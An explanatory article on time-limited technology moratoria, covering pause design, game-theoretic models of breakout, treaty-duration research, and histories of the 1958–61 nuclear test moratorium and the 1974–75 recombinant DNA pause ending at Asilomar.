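# Time-limited pauses and moratoria on technology, and what happens when they expire

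## What a time-limited pause is and the ways it can end

A moratorium, or time-limited pause, is a suspension that the people imposing it intend from the start to be temporary. Governments, scientists and companies have paused weapons tests, laboratory experiments, the building of power stations and, in 2026, the training of AI systems. In an early example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain halted nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. A pause can cover a whole technology or only one use of it.

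A moratorium differs from a ban in that its parties expect the activity to resume, at least officially, so they have to settle when the restraint ends and who decides that it has ended. A moratorium on regulating a technology is different. For example, the ten-year bar on state AI laws that the US Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 would have restricted legislators rather than developers.

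### The terms of a pause

Six features allow a comparison between pauses that otherwise have little in common: scope, length, default at expiry, lifting condition, verification and legal form.

The scope of a pause determines who must hold back and from what. A narrow scope is easier to agree on, but effort can shift to work just outside it. For example, a laboratory barred from one kind of experiment can often run a similar one. A pause can last until a set date, until a review is complete or until a stated condition is met. During a long pause, staff leave and equipment ages, so a party that wants to be able to resume quickly has to pay to stay ready. A rival may find it hard to tell this readiness from preparation to cheat.

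Expiry is the moment when an obligation ends by its own terms, and the default at expiry is what the rules provide for if nobody acts by the end date. The restraint can lapse, continue or become stricter. Legislators sometimes write a sunset clause, which ends a law or programme on a set date unless they renew it. A review clause lets the parties reconsider a restraint from a set date onwards without ending it. Inaction favours opponents of the restraint under a sunset clause, because supporters must assemble a majority in time to renew it, whereas under a review clause the opponents need the majority.

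Treaty law supplies default rules for ending or leaving a treaty when states have not negotiated their own. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, counts at least thirteen articles in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that do this. One of them, Article 56, presumes that states have no right to withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it, as the political scientist Barbara Koremenos points out in *The Continent of International Law* (2016). No comparable body of rules applies to a company's announcement of a pause, so if the company doesn't say how the pause ends, it can decide that itself.

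A lifting condition is a fact or finding that must exist before the activity may resume. Outsiders can observe some conditions, such as a working containment system or a published report, but a condition like "once it is safe" leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to judge safety. If a pause has both an end date and a lifting condition, the drafters also need to decide which one governs if the date arrives before the condition is met.

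Verification lets others check that a party is holding back. It matters most against a breakout, a rapid or secret resumption intended to gain a lead before others can respond. The response window is the time a compliant party has to respond to a breakout before it loses its position. An inspection that detects the breakout after this window has closed is of little use. Just over half of the agreements in Koremenos's random sample of treaties have monitoring provisions, some of which amount to self-reporting. Of the disarmament agreements, 63 percent formally give an intergovernmental organisation a role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

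The loosest legal form of a pause is a unilateral statement, which whoever made it can withdraw. A reciprocal promise lasts as long as each side trusts the other. Professional agreements depend on colleagues, journals and funders, who can shame a violator or cut off funding but cannot prosecute. Statutes and treaties create legal duties, though a legislature can repeal a statute and a state can often withdraw from a treaty.

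### Five endings

1. Lapse and resumption: the end date passes, nobody extends the restraint, and the activity starts again.
2. Renewal: the parties extend the pause for another term, sometimes on changed conditions.
3. Conversion into a lasting rule: a permanent ban or a standing set of regulations replaces the pause.
4. Informal observance: the parties keep to limits that no longer bind them, or never did, usually on condition that the other side does the same.
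5. Breach before the end date: a party resumes while the restraint still applies.

A single pause can go through more than one of these endings, for instance two renewals and then a lapse. A legal restraint can also lapse without anyone resuming the activity, because the work has lost its funding or appeal. An observer may then mistake indifference for informal observance of the pause.

### Why a known end date matters

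Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide every year whether to hold back or go ahead with a technology. Game theorists model this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead, although both would do better if both held back. The payoffs below are for one year, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A goes ahead | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

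In a single year, A does better by going ahead whatever B does. Going ahead gets A 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B goes ahead. B faces the same payoffs, so both go ahead and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

If A and B instead agree to pause for exactly ten years, both go ahead in year ten, as in the single-year game, because there is no later year in which either could punish the other. Both can foresee this in year nine. Since nothing A does that year will change what B does in year ten, A has no reason to hold back in year nine either. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to each earlier year, back to year one. It predicts that the pause never starts and that each side collects 10 points over the decade instead of a possible 30.

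Take away the known last year. After every year there is a probability *p* that the rivalry continues for another year in the same form. Each side follows a punishing rule: hold back as long as the other has done so, and after any breach go ahead for good. A party that keeps holding back can expect 3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² and so on, which sums to 3/(1 − *p*). A party that breaks out now gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good when

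3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cooperation can hold if *p*, the chance of another round, is at least 0.5. At *p* = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and a breach 14. At *p* = 0.25, restraint is worth 4 and a breach about 5.3, so the pause fails. Even when *p* is high, the two sides may race, because each does best to go ahead if it expects the other to.

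The threshold rises with the reward for breaking out. If a breakout is worth 10 points instead of 5, *p* has to reach (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78. Slow detection also raises the threshold. A party whose breach goes unanswered for *k* years collects 5 points in each of those years before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes *p*ᵏ ≥ 0.5. This requires *p* to be at least 0.71 for two unanswered years and 0.87 for five. Poor verification can therefore cause a pause to fail even if it has no end date.

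Political scientists call the prospect that parties will deal with each other again the "shadow of the future". Koremenos's 2009 working paper, *The Continent of International Law*, summarises two earlier works on the subject. Duncan Snidal argued that a long shadow makes punishment more credible. Kenneth Oye proposed lengthening the shadow by linking the issue to others or by dividing one large exchange into a series of smaller ones, with verification to help identify defectors. For a pause, Oye's second proposal would mean short stages, each starting only after the parties have checked compliance with the previous one.

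### Why parties keep to fixed dates anyway

Real parties often hold back under a fixed end date, and the ten-year game leaves out several reasons why they might. In the game, the two sides meet nowhere else, but real governments and companies deal with each other on many matters, and third parties watch. A breach in year ten gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If each side expects to lose more than that in reputation, because future partners will demand stricter terms, both hold back even in the last year and the unravelling does not start.

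A pause may also be renewed when it expires. Suppose the parties renew a pause of *n* years with probability *r* each time it runs out, provided that neither has broken it. A party that breaks the pause in its final year gains 2 points once but forfeits 2 points in every year of every later term. The expected number of later terms is *r*/(1 − *r*), so a party does at least as well by complying if 2*nr*/(1 − *r*) ≥ 2, which means that *r* must be at least 1/(*n* + 1). Longer terms therefore require a smaller chance of renewal. The threshold is 50 percent for a one-year term, the same as in the open-ended game, and about 9 percent for a ten-year term.

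Each side is also uncertain what kind of rival it faces. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *q* that B will hold back until A goes ahead, and that otherwise B will go ahead every year. If B goes ahead every year, A loses 1 point by holding back in the first year. If B reciprocates, A can hold back until the last year and only then go ahead, for a total of 3(*n* − 1) + 5, against 5 + (*n* − 1) from going ahead at once. Holding back at first is therefore worthwhile if *q* is at least 1/(2*n* − 1), which is one chance in three for a two-year pause and one in nineteen for a ten-year pause. Even a small chance that B will reciprocate can thus sustain a pause for most of its term. But A still goes ahead in the last year, so this model predicts trouble just before the pause expires.

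These reasons are all weak when one successful breakout would decide the contest permanently, because the winner would have no later rounds to fear and little need for a reputation.

### The case for a limited term

Koremenos argues that an end date is often what makes an agreement possible. In her formal model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states do not know how the gains from an agreement will be divided between them, and they find out by living under it. The greater the uncertainty, the more likely they are to limit the agreement's duration and plan a renegotiation. Noise in the outcomes makes renegotiation less likely, because a state that cannot tell the agreement's effects from chance learns little by waiting. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) adds that risk-averse states are more likely to choose a finite term, and that states choose one less often the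 more burdensome it is.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), by Koremenos, uses the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that the fight over shares would have been intractable under an indefinite agreement, but that every state involved could accept the quotas for a few years. The parties changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent under the last. The United States, which joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would probably have refused an indefinite commitment. Once the problem had gone, the cartel was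 no longer needed. Koremenos counts that as a success, much as treatment for a broken limb stops when the limb has healed.

The same reasoning applies to technology. At the start of a pause, nobody knows who would have gained most from going ahead or how large the danger is, and a party that would never renounce a technology for good may agree to leave it alone for two years. Parties may also be more likely to keep to an agreement during its term if the term allows for adjustment. Koremenos's chapters on flexibility provisions treat uncertainty as a major reason parties renege, so they should renege less on agreements designed to accommodate uncertainty.

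The evidence comes from 234 agreements that Koremenos drew at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, the register of treaties that states file with the UN. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders judged which problems the states faced and another recorded the clauses they wrote, so that knowing one would not bias the coding of the other. Koremenos finds that 60 percent of the agreements involve high uncertainty about the state of the world, which she defines as a real prospect that shocks will shift the gains substantially, or great doubt about how the agreement will work in practice. She reports that most of the agreements have a finite term, including just over half of the environmental ones and over 80 percent of the economic ones.

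These figures are consistent with the end-date argument, because backward induction needs parties who gain by cheating. In an earlier version of the sample, Koremenos found this enforcement problem in only 27 percent of 145 agreements, while 66 percent involved uncertainty about the state of the world. Many finite agreements therefore lack the temptation to cheat that drives the ten-year game, but a pause between technological rivals has it in full. The sample also leaves out informal agreements, which include unilateral statements and professional pacts, and the coding covers what states wrote, not whether they complied. *Design in Context* (2014) argues that theories of this kind also overlook partners' existing agreements with each other, which should influence the terms of the next one.

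A fixed term can also speed up negotiation. The expectation of a long future together makes punishment credible, but it also makes the parties bargain harder, because a bad deal would hurt them for longer. Koremenos credits this point to James Fearon's 1998 work. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff tested it in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) on a random sample of agreements, and found that those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. An end date can therefore help negotiators agree on a pause quickly, but it makes the pause less durable.

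## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each announced that they would stop testing, but they set separate conditions and never signed a moratorium agreement. By the summer of 1961, only some of those promises were still in force. Whether Moscow broke the moratorium was later disputed, and the answer depends on the wording of the announcements.

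### Separate promises

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. Fear of radioactive fallout had turned much of the world's public against testing. On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, decreed a unilateral halt, but left the Soviet government free to resume testing if the other nuclear powers continued. The Soviet Union had just completed an intensive series of tests and the United States was about to start one, so the exception was almost certain to apply. President Dwight Eisenhower complained to the Soviet leader, in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), that Moscow was promising a halt in bold headlines and qualifying it in small type.

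In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether outsiders could detect a secret test. They reported on 21 August that a workable control system was feasible. The next day, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to withhold US testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed first. As part of the agreement under negotiation, the United States would then renew the suspension a year at a time, provided that at the start of each year the inspection system was working and the parties had made satisfactory progress on wider arms control. The pause would therefore end unless these conditions were met, whereas a pause with lifting conditions continues until they are met. If the talks produced nothing, the United States would be free to test again.

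Khrushchev called a one-year halt meaningless, because a year was "precisely the time required" to prepare the next series of tests. The Soviet diplomat Arkadev forwarded his remarks to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. White House officials had considered a nine-month pause but worried that the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready to test again in mid-1959, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Khrushchev also declared that Western tests since March had released the Soviet Union from its decree to stop testing. He nevertheless agreed to open talks on 31 October and suggested limiting them to two or three weeks, but they went on for more than three years.

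The American promise was binding for about a week. On 30 October the Soviet Foreign Ministry claimed the right to keep testing until the Soviet Union had carried out as many tests as the United States and Britain had since March, and the Soviet Union set off two small devices on 1 and 3 November. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, think Moscow most likely wanted to show that it would not accept a cut-off date chosen by the West. Eisenhower answered on 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), that the tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". Neither side announced another explosion on Soviet territory for almost three years.

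### What the Geneva system could detect

The Geneva scientists proposed a network of control posts where staff would record pressure waves in air and water, pick up the radio signal from an explosion, collect radioactive debris, and record seismic waves. Only seismic waves are useful for detecting a test deep underground, and earthquakes produce them too.

The scientists relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards on every side, so every seismograph should register a push first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so a clear initial pull at some stations marks an event as natural. If the signal is so weak that background noise hides its first movement, analysts can't rule out a bomb.

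The size of the network depended on how weak a signal it had to detect. The only underground explosion with usable data was Rainier, a 1957 test in Nevada with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, or 1,700 tons of TNT. Jacobson and Stein describe three designs the experts discussed.

| Design | Control posts | Estimated ability to identify underground events |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100–110 | 5 percent of 1-kiloton explosions, 50 percent at 5 kilotons, 90 percent at 20 kilotons (Western estimate) |
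| First Western design | About 650 | 90 percent of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Compromise | About 170, plus ships | Recognises as natural about 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons, and few of those equivalent to 1 kiloton |

The experts chose the compromise, with about thirty people at each post. They expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to be indistinguishable from an explosion of about 5 kilotons. They wrote that the control organisation "can send an inspection group" in such cases, but did not settle who would decide to send it. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the scientists advising the president let their hopes for a more orderly world influence their technical answers.

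New data arrived within months, when the United States fired a series of underground shots in Nevada in October 1958, just before its suspension began. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave useful seismic readings, with magnitudes of 4.4 and 4.8. From these readings, American scientists lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Smaller earthquakes are more common, so the lower estimate meant that more earthquakes could be mistaken for an explosion of a given size. The first movements were also weaker than expected, and the scientists concluded that a signal had to be three times as strong as the background noise to be readable, instead of twice.

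On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the conference that the number of unidentifiable earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more would be at least ten times the experts' figure. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who led the evaluation, told a Senate subcommittee that the factor was closer to 15, with 700 to 3,000 such events a year, including 100 to 600 in the Soviet Union and mainland China. In practice, a network designed for 5-kiloton explosions would be reliable only at about 20 kilotons, roughly the yield of the Nagasaki bomb. The Western powers later proposed a treaty that set the lower limit for underground tests at magnitude 4.75, close to the reading from the Blanca test.

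The new figures were uncertain. Magnitudes in this range could be off by as much as 0.4, twice the correction to Rainier, and the scientists who first briefed the Geneva negotiators treated the change as within experimental error. Some members of the President's Science Advisory Committee later felt that they had approved it too hastily. According to Burr and Montford, the claim that the experts had badly understated the difficulty turned out to be wrong. Soviet negotiators could have challenged the data in a joint technical group, but for the first months of 1959 they refused to convene one.

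A state might also muffle a test on purpose. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and firmly opposed a test ban, asked scientists there and at the RAND Corporation to find ways around the Geneva system. Their most damaging idea was decoupling, which meant setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. When a bomb explodes in tightly packed rock, the hot gas crushes the rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the gas expands before it reaches the walls, presses on them less hard, and produces a much weaker wave. The physicist Hans Bethe had presented a paper at the Geneva conference arguing that decoupling was impossible. But if a cavity could make a 50-kiloton explosion register like a 5-kiloton one, a large test would fall into the range where earthquakes were hardest to rule out, and adding more posts would only partly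 help.

### Why inspections stayed unresolved

If instruments could not determine whether a signal came from a nuclear test, someone had to visit the site. The United States wanted any suspicious signal above a set size to trigger an inspection automatically. The Soviet government wanted what amounted to a veto over inspections, and control posts staffed mainly by the host country. In a second *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1959), Eisenhower proposed getting around the veto by first banning tests in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, which would not require automatic inspections, and extending the ban as negotiators solved the remaining problems. Khrushchev would not consider a partial ban at that point.

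Moscow eventually gave up the veto, and the two sides then argued over the number of inspections. In the early 1960s Washington usually asked for 20 a year, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. Moscow usually offered three. A sample could never prove that no test had taken place, but it might make cheating too risky. According to Burr and Montford, American officials also valued inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev objected to it for much the same reason, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Better seismology alone would probably not have resolved this disagreement.

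The duration of a treaty caused much less trouble. By March 1959 the negotiators had agreed that it would run indefinitely, that a party could withdraw if others did not comply, and that the parties would have to review the control system after two years. They came closest to a full agreement in the spring of 1960, on a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones and put a moratorium on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium for a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of an agreement at the summit disappeared.

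This second moratorium was meant to give scientists time for research. In October 1959 Senator Hubert Humphrey had suggested that the powers ban the tests they could monitor and suspend the rest for a limited period, in the hope that scientists would learn to detect small underground tests before it ended. On 28 August 1961 the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, added a procedure under which a panel of scientists from the countries on the control commission would recommend better instruments and a lower threshold six months before the moratorium expired. By then the Soviet Union was insisting that a test ban could come only as part of general and complete disarmament. Washington had made its own link to wider disarmament in 1958 but had since dropped it.

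### Expiry without resumption

Eisenhower's original one-year moratorium was due to end on 31 October 1959, but in August the United States extended it to 31 December. On 28 August the Soviet government made a new promise, with no end date, not to resume nuclear explosions. The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Atom Tests* (1959) that the Soviet Union would be free of this pledge "only in the case of resumption" by the Western powers.

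Four months later, on 29 December, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American moratorium would expire on 31 December and that the United States considered itself free to resume testing. He said it would announce its intention before resuming tests, and would meanwhile continue its weapon research and laboratory-type experiments.

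For another twenty months none of the three powers announced a test. The United States observed the moratorium only informally, since its one remaining commitment was to give notice before it resumed testing. France, which had no part in the Geneva talks, exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested again afterwards. The Soviet Union protested but did not resume testing.

Pressure to test grew on both sides. In February 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff urged President John F. Kennedy to resume testing unless the talks produced a treaty within sixty days, and by July a Gallup poll found that Americans favoured resuming by more than two to one. Kennedy asked a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky whether the Soviet Union might be testing in secret. The panel concluded in August that secret Soviet tests were feasible, that there was no evidence whether any had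 taken place, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume. Kennedy held off resuming tests, partly to keep the support of neutral governments.

On 30 August 1961, Washington time, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September.

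### Was the resumption a breach?

Jacobson and Stein write that the Soviet Union broke the moratorium, and American officials said much the same. Whether they were right depends on what still bound each government in August 1961. The United States had promised only to give notice before it tested. The Soviet Union had its pledge of August 1959. The UN General Assembly had also urged the parties in 1958 not to test while they were negotiating. The Geneva talks were still in session, but the UN request was not legally binding.

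The case for a breach rests on the Soviet pledge of August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers resumed testing. Neither the United States nor Britain had done so. The French tests are a weak justification, because France had never tested when the pledge was made and so could not "resume" testing, and in the same statement the Soviet government offered a treaty only to the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union also kept its pledge for eighteen months after the first French explosion, which suggests that it did not think at the time that France had released it.

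In the Soviet Union's defense, France was a Western power and an American ally, and Moscow could argue that French tests helped the whole alliance. The Soviet pledge was also unilateral, so Moscow could withdraw it, and the United States had made no matching promise since the end of 1959. The Soviet Union announced its decision a day or two before the first explosion, and Eisenhower had promised only to give notice.

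On balance, the Soviet Union broke its 1959 pledge, which was still in force when it resumed testing. The argument that French tests had released it requires a strained reading of the pledge. The Soviet Union did not break an agreement with the United States, because the two countries had none. The United States had let its own pledge expire and was observing the moratorium only informally. Letting the pledge expire kept Washington free to test but weakened its later complaint that Moscow had violated a common rule.

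### Laboratory work during the pause

The American laboratories kept working, and some of their work came close to testing. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes a safety problem that designers at Los Alamos found in June 1959. A nuclear weapon uses ordinary high explosive to squeeze its nuclear material, and designers call the weapon "one-point safe" if an accident that sets off this explosive at any single point cannot cause a significant nuclear yield. New calculations suggested that the result depended heavily on which point went off first, which cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military halted some production and restricted how crews could handle the weapons.

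The laboratory would normally have settled the matter with a nuclear test. Instead it proposed hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists detonate the high explosive around far too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion. They repeat the shot with slightly more material each time until they detect the beginnings of a chain reaction. Eisenhower approved the plan on condition that no shot released more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. A message dated 31 December 1959, the day the moratorium expired, confirmed to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that such experiments were "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

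The first shot took place underground on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35 shots, and Livermore carried out fewer in Nevada. Most released little or no nuclear energy, and the largest, in June 1961, released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound of explosive. The programme went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos until George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, mentioned it in his 1976 memoir.

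These experiments did not break any American promise, because Eisenhower had publicly reserved the right to laboratory-type experiments and the shots began after the moratorium had expired. But the American government alone had decided what counted as a test, and Thorn and Westervelt, both writing from Los Alamos, concede that nobody had ever officially defined a nuclear explosion. A Soviet laboratory could have run the same programme without the Geneva network detecting it.

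The hydronuclear experiments could not replace testing, and they were of almost no use for designing new weapons of the more efficient kind then entering service. Los Alamos could replace one unsafe weapon with a safer version that it happened to have tested before 1958, but another had no such alternative and had to wait until testing resumed. The pause also reduced the laboratory's testing staff. Much of it had already moved to other work when the safety problem appeared, less than a year into the moratorium. The hydronuclear programme rebuilt part of the lost expertise.

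### Secret preparation and a slow reply

Experts cited by Jacobson and Stein estimated that the Soviet series must have taken at least six months to prepare, and more likely a year or more. Jacobson and Stein think that preparations may have begun soon after the failed Paris summit and were clearly under way by March 1961, when the Kennedy administration presented its new proposals in Geneva. Moscow could still have made the final decision shortly before the first explosion. Preparation alone did not break the Soviet pledge, which covered only explosions. Some writers later claimed that the Soviet Union had also tested secretly during the pause, but Jacobson and Stein found no public evidence for this.

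The United States had let its readiness to test decline. In the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), John Foster writes that after 1958 the country dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific. Foster directed Livermore in 1961 and had argued for a limited resumption that summer, so he is not a neutral witness, but the record of that autumn supports his account. Kennedy had decided against large preparations because he doubted that the government could keep them secret. He expected the world to read them as a decision to test, which would cause the diplomatic damage of resuming without producing any tests.

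In the summer of 1961, Dean and John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, offered to let Soviet or neutral experts inspect American test sites for signs of preparation if the Soviet Union would open its own. Moscow rejected the idea several times as impractical. Such visits would have addressed the weak point of this pause better than the Geneva network could, because the network was meant to detect explosions, and the preparations that gave the Soviet Union its head start produced no seismic signal.

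Khrushchev told McCloy that his scientists and military leaders were pressing to test a 100-megaton bomb (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons), and Dean warned Washington by cable that he expected the Soviet Union to resume testing. The US government responded only by increasing surveillance.

The Soviet Union then carried out 45 tests in 65 days, by Foster's count, 14 of them above a megaton. *Russia Explodes Tenth Device In Series*, a Reuter dispatch of September 1961, reported ten tests in the first two weeks. On 27 October the UN General Assembly asked Moscow not to carry out a planned explosion of 50 megatons or more, but Moscow set off the bomb on 30 October. The table *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* lists the largest Soviet yield as 50 megatons, while Jacobson and Stein report an estimate of 58 and Foster gives 63. Even the lowest figure is more than three times the yield of Bravo, the 15-megaton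 American test of 1954. Bethe, who led the American evaluation of the series, calculated that the bomb would have yielded 100 megatons or more with a uranium casing instead of a lead one.

Kennedy waited a few days before ordering new tests so that world opinion would stay focused on the Soviet action. The White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "primarily a form of atomic blackmail" and expressed confidence in the American stockpile. On 5 September Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. The first shot, on 15 September, opened Operation Nougat, a series of more than forty explosions, mostly in Nevada, that ran into 1962. Jacobson and Stein call the early tests minor, because the country was not prepared for major ones. Atmospheric testing did not resume until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion, when the 36-shot Operation Dominic began in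 the Pacific.

The breakout worked in the sense that the Soviet Union finished a whole test series before the United States could begin a comparable one. But it did not decide the arms race, because the United States still had a large arsenal and could respond with its own tests within a year. Only weeks before the breakout, the Panofsky panel had seen no urgent need for American tests. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, according to Burr and Montford.

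### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

Few of the nuclear powers wanted to resume the moratorium. In the autumn of 1961 the General Assembly passed a resolution, by 71 votes to 20, urging them to do so until they had a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet bloc all voted against it.

The solution was to ban the tests that each side could already detect on its own. Senator Albert Gore, an adviser to the American delegation, had recommended this in November 1958. On 3 September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests that produce fallout, with no international control system. Jacobson and Stein write that the two leaders mainly wanted to embarrass Moscow, but would have kept to the agreement. Khrushchev refused. In November the Soviet government proposed a similar ban, but added a moratorium on underground tests until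 the parties agreed on how to monitor them.

Disagreement over the number of on-site inspections continued to block a complete ban. By 1963 Washington had reduced its demand to between eight and ten a year, and Kennedy would have considered five or six, but Khrushchev was offering two or three. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It avoided the dispute by prohibiting only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each party monitors with its own instruments. The treaty has no end date, though a party can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The moratorium thus led to a lasting ban on the kinds of test that caused most fallout. Underground tests stayed legal and became routine. France and China did not sign, and both tested in the atmosphere for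 years afterwards.

The events of 1961 shaped the terms on which the treaty passed the Senate. The Joint Chiefs could probably have defeated it there, and they agreed to support it only if the administration met their conditions. These became four safeguards: a continuing programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, better means of monitoring other countries, and a standing ability to resume tests in the prohibited environments. The last, known as Safeguard C, was a direct response to the eight months it had taken to restart atmospheric testing. Ogle wrote his history at the suggestion of the official who ran the Safeguard C programme, as background for whoever might have to resume such tests. By 1985, after two decades, Foster judged that underground testing sustained only a small fraction of the capability needed to resume atmospheric tests.

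## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–1975 and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists throughout the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut DNA from two organisms and join the pieces into a single molecule. They then insert the molecule into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides. No government had ordered the pause, and it ended seven months later, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for most of the work.

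### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already given up one such experiment. In 1971 his laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a telephone call from Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who objected that the virus might end up in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

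In the summer of 1973, scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. By then other researchers were requesting plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes and can pass to one another. According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to learn that some researchers wanted the plasmids for the kind of tumour virus experiment he had renounced.

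The committee's appeal, usually called the Berg letter, came out on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to produce toxins, unless bacteria already had the trait;
- joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself inside cells.

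The pause did not cover most other work. The letter asked researchers only to "carefully" weigh plans to put animal DNA into bacteria, even though many animal cells share sequences with tumour viruses. The pause also did not cover commercial preparation, and Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the pause was in force.

The letter set no end date for the deferral, which would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The closing paragraph set a weaker condition, that researchers wait until there had been "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and some resolution of the open questions. The committee separately recommended an international meeting early the following year.

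Under the letter's terms, the pause could have outlasted the meeting. The letter did not specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met, or what would happen if the meeting ended in disagreement. In practice the conference filled both gaps, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) later described the pause as a moratorium until an international meeting could convene.

### How the conference lifted the pause

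The Asilomar conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, along with experts on its hazards. Working groups had drafted proposals beforehand, and at the end of the third day the organisers combined the conclusions into a provisional statement. On the last day the participants debated it section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions.

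Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, write that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult. The case for lifting the pause therefore rested on the letter's alternative condition, adequate ways to prevent spread, which was only partly met. Scientists at the meeting had worked out how to develop bacteria and carrier DNA that would survive poorly outside a laboratory, but these were not yet available, so the conference allowed some experiments at once and made others wait for the safer strains.

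Its rule was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Minimal-risk work required only ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. Low-risk work added safety cabinets for procedures that produce airborne droplets, and a ban on sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. Moderate-risk laboratories also had to keep their air pressure lower than that outside, so that air would flow in. High-risk work required airlocks, a change of clothing, showers on leaving, and treatment of air and waste.

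Biological containment uses weakened organisms, so that an escaped microbe is unlikely to survive or pass on its foreign DNA. Researchers can weaken the host (the cell that receives the DNA), the vector (the plasmid or virus that carries it in), or both.

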